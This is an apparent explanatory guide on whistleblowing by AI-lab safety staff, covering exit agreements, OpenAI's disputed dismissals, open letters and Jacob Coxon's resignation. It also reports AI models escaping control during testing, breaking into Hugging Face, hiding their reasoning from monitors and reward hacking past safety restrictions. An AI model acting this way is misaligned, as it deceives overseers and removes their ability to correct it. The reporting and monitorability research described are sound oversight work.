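A law against retaliation helps employees only after a company has punished them. Many employees never speak up because of contracts they have signed. Those who do may lose their jobs and then have to prove why they were dismissed.

### How contracts silence staff

A confidentiality agreement forbids employees from revealing non-public information, such as a model's design or its test results. Nearly every technology company uses one, because an engineer could otherwise take years of research to a competitor. But these agreements usually also cover evidence that a company skipped a safety test.

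A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on facts everybody knows. A former employee who has signed one could break it by publicly agreeing with a critical newspaper article. Protecting trade secrets doesn't justify such an agreement, because the agreement protects only the company's reputation.

To enforce either agreement in court, a company has to sue a former employee and prove the breach, while reporters repeat the original criticism. Threatening the person's vested equity is much easier. The company can cancel the shares or refuse to let the person sell them, and the former employee then has to find a lawyer and sue.

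The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids contracts that impede reports to the agency. Since 2022, California has required separation agreements with a non-disparagement term to state that the employee may still discuss conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. The employee must also get at least five business days to consult a lawyer. Both rules give little protection to someone who wants to describe a danger that involves no illegal conduct.

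### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI gave departing employees a release to sign that banned them from ever criticizing the company and from revealing the ban. Those who did not sign within 60 days could lose their vested equity.

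Kokotajlo refused to sign. The equity he risked, worth nearly $2 million, made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. An ordinary confidentiality agreement still prevented him from saying everything he knew.

Vox published the terms on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature, though the signature does not prove that he had read them closely. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and had released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where those terms were mutual.

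The agreements lasted only a few days once the public knew about them. Their secrecy had helped protect them, because staff who cannot mention a contract cannot easily compare terms or negotiate together. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had included non-disparagement terms, and promised not to enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

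OpenAI's retreat left the confidentiality agreements in place. When Kokotajlo spoke to The New York Times that June, his only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that the agreements may explain why the charges had so little substance. That is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether the whistleblowers were unable to say more or had little to add.

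In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate the company's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the agreements:

- banned disparagement without an exception for reports to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities; and
- made staff give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

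OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The SEC is not publicly known to have penalized the company over the agreements. Any penalty might have been small for a company as large as OpenAI, and the bad publicity probably mattered more. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private company, $225,000 for separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. The largest penalty of this type, against J.P. Morgan Securities in January 2024, was $18 million.

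### Two disputed dismissals

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner says that he shared a memo on OpenAI's security with the board after a major security incident, and that the company reprimanded him for it. According to thezvi's summary, he says OpenAI then looked for a reason to dismiss him. The alleged leak was a brainstorming document that he had sent to three outside researchers and considered harmless, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI later told The New York Times that it appreciated his concerns and that they had not led to his departure.

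Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over the memo. Proof of this would be unusually good evidence of the company's motive. Even with it, he might have lost in court, because bad security is not necessarily illegal and California's general whistleblower law might not have covered the memo.

The second case concerns Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company dismissed her in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to the launch of a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, and that the decision had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot’s “adult mode” reportedly fired*, which relies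 on reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

The timing gives some reason for suspicion, but a company has to take a discrimination complaint seriously no matter who is accused. To judge the case, an outsider would need information that probably only OpenAI has in full: whether the colleague complained before or after Beiermeister objected to the launch, what the investigators found, and how the company had treated other managers accused of the same thing.

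### The three researchers dismissed in 2026

The best documented dispute concerns Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026. All three had co-written a 2025 paper on reading a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes how they spent the summer trying to keep those notes readable.

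Some companies were considering designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive and, after OpenAI authorized him to speak to Greenblatt, shared a version with Greenblatt that left out company secrets.

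Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started a leak investigation. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

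OpenAI says the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's 9 October statement, which refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". In the statement, OpenAI adds that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. It has also alleged a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but has not published details.

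The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak, who wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes the letter, in which the three say they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but he has also written that part of him hopes it was only a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

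Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's e-mail. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. It is therefore unclear what Wang did that OpenAI considers misconduct.

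No court has ruled on the dismissals. Constantin reports that twenty House Democrats have asked OpenAI what the three shared and why it was a fireable offence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so it is not a retaliation claim.

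The state's lawsuit could still help a dismissed employee. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If he can prove this, an employee who complained about monitoring will find it easier to show reasonable grounds. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

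### Why an outside evaluator may not count

METR, an outside evaluator, knows far more about AI than most regulators do, but most whistleblower laws would not protect an employee who takes a safety concern there, because it is neither a manager nor a public body. California's general law covers reports to a colleague with authority to investigate, and a lawyer could argue that an evaluator the company has brought in plays the same role. But the evaluator's researchers are not the company's employees, and a court might well reject the argument. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets doesn't cover disclosures to evaluators either.

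An employee who talks to an evaluator therefore depends mainly on the company's permission. That permission may cover one subject and not another, and it may be hard to prove later. Greenblatt's position made this worse because he was helping METR with the Hugging Face logs, which Korbak was supposed to discuss with METR, while also campaigning against the kind of model design that OpenAI most wanted to keep secret. An employee with permission to discuss the logs with him could still break company rules by discussing the design.

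Written limits on what staff may share would help, because employees would know in advance what is off limits. When Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" in autumn 2026, it told its employees to share information with them but excluded certain categories, including model architectures. Those limits could stop METR from learning about the change that worried the OpenAI researchers, but a safety lead who thinks an excluded subject is dangerous can take it to a regulator instead.

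Balesni and Korbak may have a better legal claim based on the concerns they raised inside OpenAI than on their contacts with outsiders, because executives are suitable recipients for such concerns. They would still have to connect their worry about unreadable reasoning to a breach of law, or to a specific catastrophic danger under SB 53.

### Information security or retaliation

OpenAI's questions about the Signal chats were not in themselves retaliation. The company had good reason to look for a leak. The design of an unreleased model is valuable to competitors, and Free Press Journal reports an arrest a few weeks earlier over the alleged bugging of OpenAI's meeting rooms. California restricts employers' access to workers' personal messages but makes an exception for investigations of suspected misconduct.

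An investigation with a proper purpose can still end in retaliation if managers use a small breach as an excuse to remove a critic. The best evidence is often how the company treated other staff who did the same thing. OpenAI questioned more people than it is known to have dismissed. If one of the others had used disappearing messages with an outsider but had never criticized the company and kept their job, the researchers would have a strong argument that OpenAI retaliated against them. OpenAI's account would be more credible if it had dismissed uncritical employees for the same conduct.

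It also matters whether a clear rule existed beforehand. OpenAI says its policies were clear and that it had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Both could be right, because companies often tolerate a habit their rules forbid. Enforcing such a rule for the first time against a critic looks suspicious.

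The weakest part of OpenAI's account is its failure to identify the information the researchers allegedly mishandled. The company can't describe a secret design in public, but secrecy doesn't explain why, as the researchers claim, it never told them in writing what the information was, since they already knew the company's secrets. Its lawyers may have advised saying as little as possible, which is common when a lawsuit is likely.

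The researchers' evidence is also incomplete, because the messages that might have cleared them were automatically deleted and neither side can easily show what they contained. On the public evidence, OpenAI's explanation is incomplete but not implausible.

The dismissals may deter other staff whatever the company intended, and Korbak says former colleagues have told him as much. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI dismissed the three two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that commits companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. An auditor will learn less from employees who think they could lose their jobs over a conversation.

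### Proving a retaliation claim

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, and in broad outline under California law, an employee has to show that:

1. they made a protected disclosure;
2. someone involved in the punishment knew or suspected this;
3. the company then punished them; and
4. the disclosure was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision.

Punishment soon after a report is evidence of the fourth point but rarely proves it alone. Since 2024, California has presumed retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. The company can rebut this by giving a legitimate reason for the punishment, and the employee then has to show that the report still contributed to it.

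The table applies these points to the three disputes. It covers only what the parties and reporters have made public.

| | Aschenbrenner | Beiermeister | Balesni, Korbak and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible protected act | Sharing a security memo with directors | Objecting to a launch and raising child-safety concerns | Warning inside the company that models were becoming harder to monitor |
| Company's knowledge | Likely; he says it reprimanded him | Likely, since she objected as a vice president | Likely for Balesni and Korbak; less clear for Wang |
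| Timing | Interval unclear | Within weeks | Within two months of Balesni's August proposal |
| Company's stated reason | Leaking | Sex discrimination | Mishandling sensitive information |
| Main difficulty for the employee | The memo may not have reported a breach of law | The stated reason has nothing to do with safety | The concerns may not be protected, and some messages are gone |

If the employee proves all four points, the company can still argue that it would have done the same anyway, but it must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, as SB 53 also requires. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that a company would have dismissed a safety lead for copying files even without the whistleblowing. The company would win under the ordinary civil standard of more than 50%. Courts don't put an exact figure on clear and convincing evidence, but 60% would probably not be enough,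 so the safety lead would win.

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. This helps employees whose managers sincerely believed they were enforcing a security rule. Such a manager may bear no grudge against a critic but still inspect the critic's phone more closely than anyone else's because of what the critic reported.

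### How long claims take and how often they succeed

Trevor Murray, who brought that case, lost his job at the bank UBS in February 2012. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017. An appeals court threw out the verdict in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2024. In February 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict again because of an error in the judge's instructions to the jury, which left Murray without a final judgment thirteen years after his dismissal.

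Most cases end much sooner, often because they are settled or dismissed. An employee must normally file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days. If the department reaches no final decision within 180 days of the filing, the employee can move the case to federal court. California gives most employees three years to sue under its general whistleblower law, but some contracts send such disputes to private arbitration. Even the quickest of these routes is unlikely to affect a release two weeks away.

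Employees who bring whistleblower complaints to the Labor Department seldom win a ruling. The law professor Richard Moberly found that in the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, employees won 3.6% of the cases that investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to the department's judges. Later official tables, which cover the many whistleblower laws that the department enforces, also show findings for the employee in only a few percent of completed cases, though settlements have been several times as common.

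A well-prepared safety lead may have a better chance than the 4% in these figures. Some complaints are weak, and a settlement can be a good result. Moberly found that many employees lost on legal grounds, for example because they had missed a deadline or worked for a company that the law did not cover. A lawyer can check both in an afternoon. The figures are also weak evidence about California's courts, where many AI researchers would bring their claims. Still, an employee who needs the job shouldn't count on a court to restore it.

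### Lawful precautions

A safety lead should see an independent lawyer before disclosing anything, and ideally before the dispute becomes hostile. The lawyer should have handled whistleblower cases and have no ties to the company. The first meeting can cover which law applies, who may receive the report, the deadline for filing a claim, and what the company can do under the employee's equity documents. If security staff ask to see a personal phone, the employee can ask for time to call the lawyer before answering. Deleting messages at that point could look like destroying evidence.

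Employees also take a risk if they copy or remove company documents without legal advice. Some courts have excused whistleblowers who took a few clearly relevant papers, but the outcome is hard to predict. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an age discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that misconduct discovered after a dismissal can limit what an employee recovers. Suppose a company unlawfully dismisses a researcher who earns $300,000 a year, and six months later discovers that the researcher had copied files, an offense for which it would have dismissed anyone. If the case ends two years after the dismissal, the researcher might recover $150,000 in lost pay instead of $600,000, and would probably not get the job back.

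A dated record of concerns is safer. The safety lead can keep a short log at home, without confidential details, and leave the evidence in the company's approved systems. The log might read: "4 September: asked head of research in writing to delay the run. 6 September: she refused." Such notes help establish who knew about a concern and when. Records of permissions are also useful. If Wang has a copy of her request to lose access to the executive's e-mail, or Balesni has OpenAI's written authorization to speak to Greenblatt, those messages could be among their best evidence.

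Several organisations support whistleblowers:

- AIWI runs a service named Third Opinion, which lets insiders put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. This can help someone who isn't sure whether a test result is alarming.
- Psst.org lets people store information in an encrypted digital safe and looks for others with similar concerns. This could help colleagues who, like the Boeing whistleblowers, don't know about one another.
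- Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit law firm, represented Frances Haugen.
- Protect runs a free advice line in the United Kingdom.

An employee's conversations with a support group might not be privileged unless the group is acting as the employee's lawyer, so a court might force either side to reveal them. Giving such a group confidential files could also breach the employee's contract, as giving them to METR might. It is safer to begin by describing the problem in general terms and asking for a lawyer.

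## Going public by resignation, open letter or the press

American law hardly protects people who raise safety concerns publicly, but most of the well-known warnings from AI company staff have been public. An employee can resign and explain why, sign an open letter with colleagues, or talk to reporters anonymously.

| | Named resignation | Collective letter | Anonymous disclosure to reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
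| Credibility | Giving up a job suggests sincerity, but the facts still need support | Shows that many insiders agree, often on vague wording | Depends on documents, the number of sources and the reporter's checks |
| Legal exposure | Low for opinions, high for confidential details | Usually low, especially if the employer approves | High if the company traces the source |
| Reach | Usually small, occasionally enormous | Wide if well-known people sign | Wide if a major outlet publishes the story |
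| Control over the message | Complete until other people retell it | Shared with the other signatories | Mostly the reporter's |

Whether staff resign publicly, sign an open letter or go to the press, stating opinions is legally safer than disclosing details. Someone who says "I think we are moving too fast" reveals no trade secret, though they could still breach a non-disparagement agreement. California limits employers' control over their staff's political activity, which may help employees who petition the government. Federal labor law protects non-managerial staff who act together over their working conditions, but it may not cover a letter about dangers to the public.

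### Evidence and judgement

A public warning can contain new evidence, an expert's judgement, or both. New evidence is a fact about a company or model that outsiders did not know, such as the date of a skipped test. A judgement is the expert's conclusion from the facts, many of which may already be public.

*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) quotes an unnamed source who describes "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers after the Hugging Face incident. This is a second-hand report of other people's judgement. The article also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which recorded 19 actions that OpenAI and Anthropic models took without permission in cyber tests, such as trying to set up false identities online. Readers who doubt that number can ask the institute what the 19 actions were, but they can't check the reported concern in the same way.

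Many warnings about AI have been judgements about its risks. In May 2023 hundreds of executives and academics signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI (Los Angeles Times, *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology*, 2023). The signatories told the public how worried they were, but not what any particular company had done. Frances Haugen's Facebook documents and the messages reporters saw about monitoring at OpenAI are different evidence, because they record what people inside the companies wrote at the time.

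An insider's judgement is still some evidence, but it is easy to overcount. Colleagues at one company tend to be right or wrong together, so a thousand signatures are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate investigations.

### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, came from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, and of these only Nanda still worked at either company. The four current OpenAI employees all stayed anonymous. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

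The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. They said that until governments oversee the companies effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable, and confidentiality agreements prevent staff from doing so. The argument did not depend on secret information, and the letter contained none.

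It made four demands of AI companies. No frontier developer appears to have adopted them all, though OpenAI and Anthropic have taken steps that partly match some of them.

| Demand | Closest known step by a company |
|---|---|
| No agreements against risk-related criticism, and no threats to vested equity because of it | OpenAI had dropped most of its non-disparagement terms days earlier; in July 2024 Anthropic promised not to enforce its own against people who raised safety concerns |
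| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Both companies accept anonymous reports internally, but neither is known to offer a single channel to all three recipients |
| A culture that lets staff raise risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets | Some employees do this, but without a clear written guarantee |
| No retaliation for publicly sharing confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | None known |

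The letter probably deserves little credit for this. OpenAI changed its exit agreements after press coverage in May, and The Decoder noted when the letter came out that the company already had an anonymous hotline.

The fourth demand requires the most of companies, and the signatories tried to limit it. They accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use it first. A company could still object that the employee would decide when the process had failed, and that competitors might then read its secrets in the press. As a compromise, the independent organisation could decide whether the company had dealt with the concern. This would be slower, but the employee would no longer be the only judge of whether disclosure was necessary.

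### Pacing the Frontier

Two years later, about a hundred times as many people signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing this work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

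A copy of the first day's list by akrolsmir, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories: 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by early August. The first list includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Of its signatories, 267 (24%) are anonymous, compared with 46% for the Right to Warn letter. Quite a few people evidently preferred to stay anonymous even when their own chief executive had signed.

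*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces an estimate that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind unit had signed the letter. These figures are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. Employees who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree with the letter, since many in sales or recruiting may never have considered signing.

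The signatories soon lost some control over their message. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented their request for tools as a request for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

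Others thought the wording too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, objected to the letter's opening sentence, which says AI could improve the world dramatically but that this is not guaranteed. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the commutes it might offer. thezvi agreed with much of this but thought many fewer people would have signed the letter if it had used a stronger word such as "stop".

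OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. This probably made it easier for staff to sign, and it showed officials that the request had support from the companies that any such tools would constrain. But people risk little by signing a letter their employer likes, so their signatures are weaker evidence of how worried they are.

An open letter that the employer endorses can collect many more names than one it opposes, but each name is weaker evidence of alarm. In a made-up example, 15% of worried employees and 5% of unworried ones would sign an endorsed letter, while only 2% of worried employees and 0.1% of unworried ones would sign an opposed letter. A worried employee is then three times as likely as an unworried one to sign the endorsed letter, and 20 times as likely to sign the opposed one.

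The endorsement also committed the companies to little, because the letter asked nothing of them directly. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, but that statement did not commit it to delaying a particular model. A commenter on thezvi's article argued that staff letters work when they press management, as OpenAI employees did when they demanded Sam Altman's return. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that credible public signals make it politically safer for officials to act. Both could be right. An employer's endorsement helps a letter that asks the government for something, but a letter meant to criticize the employer should probably include at least one request that the employer would find inconvenient.

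Staff had written such a letter earlier in 2026. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for the business that Anthropic had lost by refusing, so their managers would have put that business at risk by agreeing to the letter.

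### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee. Six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, he resigned and explained why on X. Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

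His argument was more careful than that line suggests. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. In the long version of his thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken the dangers to heart, whereas people at Anthropic understood them but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so Anthropic had to get there first. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought that avoiding a global race might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

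Coxon supported these claims with the Hugging Face incident, which was already public, and with his own experience of colleagues, including executives, who expressed fear in private and chose more moderate words for the press. His account of his colleagues was new, or at least newly confirmed, but he did not attach messages or name the executives. The thread does not identify an unsafe model, a failed test or a broken commitment, so it probably exposed him to little legal risk, but it also gave a regulator little to investigate.

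The thread drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Few warnings by AI researchers have spread so far, though some of those views may be from people who scrolled past. The article credits the thread's reach to Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). Within a day of the resignation, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

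The 10% in Hubinger's reply is a personal estimate, and another well-informed researcher might say 1% or 50% after seeing the same results. His statement that the company lacks a plan deserves more weight, because someone in his job should know whether it has one. His reply also made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, though this effect is difficult to separate from that of the Hugging Face incident, which had given the public a concrete reason to listen weeks earlier.

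Inside Anthropic, one employee wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public" and that this was a good thing, according to a New York Times report reprinted by The Irish Times. Staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Six people told the reporters that some employees were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he worried AI would kill everyone. These were still judgements, but the people making them had kept their jobs. Within days the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were also calling for a slower pace.

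Two days after Coxon resigned, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She asked people who stayed in their jobs to consider how to use the leverage that staying gave them.

A group that spans several companies could help a lone safety lead find out whether other companies also shorten a particular test. Its members could also ask all the companies for the same safeguard at once, so that none could say its competitors would refuse. They would have to do this without exchanging trade secrets, which is hard when the dispute concerns how a company trains an unreleased model. The coalition is too new to have shown whether it can make a company keep a commitment.

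### The November 2026 Axios account

On 24 November 2026, Mills published the account of unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. It was based on more than two dozen sources and contained more new evidence than Coxon's thread. The sources described models that hid their reasoning and explained a problem with reinforcement learning, in which a company rewards a model for passing tests. As models become more capable, they get better at earning the reward without doing what the test was meant to measure, and they sometimes bypass safety restrictions because cheating scores higher.

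Other parts of the account were forecasts, such as one researcher's statement that if companies keep making models smarter until they surpass people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Several employees thought their executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026).

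OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, IBTimes UK reports. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security. Neither company is reported to have disputed that some models concealed their reasoning. Anthropic's point about internal models is a good one, since an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But Anthropic thereby concedes that withholding a release does not remove the danger, which gives some support to the employees who want to stop training such models.

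More than two dozen sources make it unlikely that only a few malcontents are alarmed. They are weaker evidence for any particular claim, because several people may have heard about the same test from the same colleague. A company's own admission can be stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on trusting unnamed sources. NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, a CNBC report from May 2025, quotes industry insiders, some of them unnamed because they lacked permission to speak. It also reports that OpenAI released a model that April although some expert testers thought its behavior felt "off", and that the company later called this "the wrong call".

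### Why people distrust public warnings

Warning that a product might destroy the world makes it sound powerful, which attracts investors. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that AI companies have warned of extreme danger for years while their business has grown enormously. Freedom Bunker responded to the November account with "AI FUD is back" (FUD stands for fear, uncertainty and doubt).

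The suspicion that a warning is marketing is reasonable when it comes from a chief executive, and somewhat reasonable when companies endorse a letter. It is weaker for Coxon, who gave up his job and told the public that his employer was behaving irresponsibly. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he also denied the fear was a marketing stunt, though a marketer would presumably deny it too. Unnamed sources who accuse their executives of neglecting safety also seem unlikely to be advertising for the company. On the day Axios published their account, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price in early trading. The article may not have caused the fall, but there is little sign that it helped the company promote itself. A warning that makes money for someone can still be true, so the motive is a reason to check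 the claim rather than dismiss it.

Outsiders cannot check many of the claims, so critics are right to give them less weight. The companies are partly to blame, because their confidentiality agreements prevent staff from publishing the evidence that critics ask for. A company therefore looks evasive if it dismisses a warning as unproven while refusing to show an independent evaluator the test results that it alone holds.

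The public may also tire of warnings. Two people told The New York Times that some AI workers joked they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Readers learn less from each new letter that repeats an old judgement, and if the predicted disaster does not arrive, they may stop listening before a better-supported warning comes. Coxon's audience suggests that people were still listening in September 2026, after more than three years of prominent warnings. A safety lead can reduce the risk by speaking publicly only when there is something new to report, such as a missed deadline, and leaving general statements of alarm to others.

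Loss of trust inside the company is perhaps the most serious harm of going public, because safety work depends on people sharing awkward results. Managers who fear a leak may tell safety staff less and restrict access to new models. An anonymous disclosure can also put innocent colleagues under suspicion, as may have happened to the three researchers OpenAI dismissed after its leak investigation. A signed resignation that reveals no secrets does less damage to trust, since nobody has to guess who wrote it. But keeping staff quiet isn't enough to preserve trust, because employees who see the company ignore internal warnings already have reason to distrust it.

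### Making a warning checkable

Coxon told an interviewer that things could already be out of control by the end of 2027, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Because he said "could", a quiet 2027 would not prove him wrong. A checkable warning states what happened, when, and which record would show it. Suppose that a safety lead wants to say, "My company is reckless about monitoring." A better version might read:

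> Between 3 and 10 August the company ran hacking tests on an unreleased model with its monitor switched off. I saw the monitor's log on 11 August. I do not know whether the model did any harm. The company can settle the matter by showing the log to an independent evaluator.

This version separates what the employee saw from what they don't know, and it could be proved false. It also leaves out the model's design and the content of the tests. A forecast is harder to put in this form, but the person making it can name an earlier sign. Someone who expects models to escape human control within five years might predict that, within twelve months, a monitor will miss more than half of the bad behavior planted to test it.

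The details that let others check a warning are often confidential. Even the sample above might breach an employee's contract, and a unique date could reveal who wrote it. The employee can have a lawyer read two versions, then give the full one to a regulator in confidence and make the more general one public. A reporter who has seen the log can also confirm that it exists without printing it.

Checking an employee's claim also requires that the records survive. Carson (2026), who runs an advocacy group for AI regulation, argues in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* that the law should make companies report serious incidents during internal training and testing and preserve the logs. He would also guarantee independent auditors access, since OpenAI controlled the timing and scope of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face incident. Under such rules,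 an employee would need to publish little more than a date and the name of a test, because an auditor could look up the rest.

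## Taking a safety concern to Congress

Members of Congress can hear confidential details from a safety lead and then question the company in their own names. They can't order the company to delay a release, and they rarely act quickly. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, and a Senate subcommittee held its hearing on rogue AI agents 71 days later, on 30 September. Congress is therefore more useful for a danger that will last months than for a launch two weeks away.

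### Choosing an office

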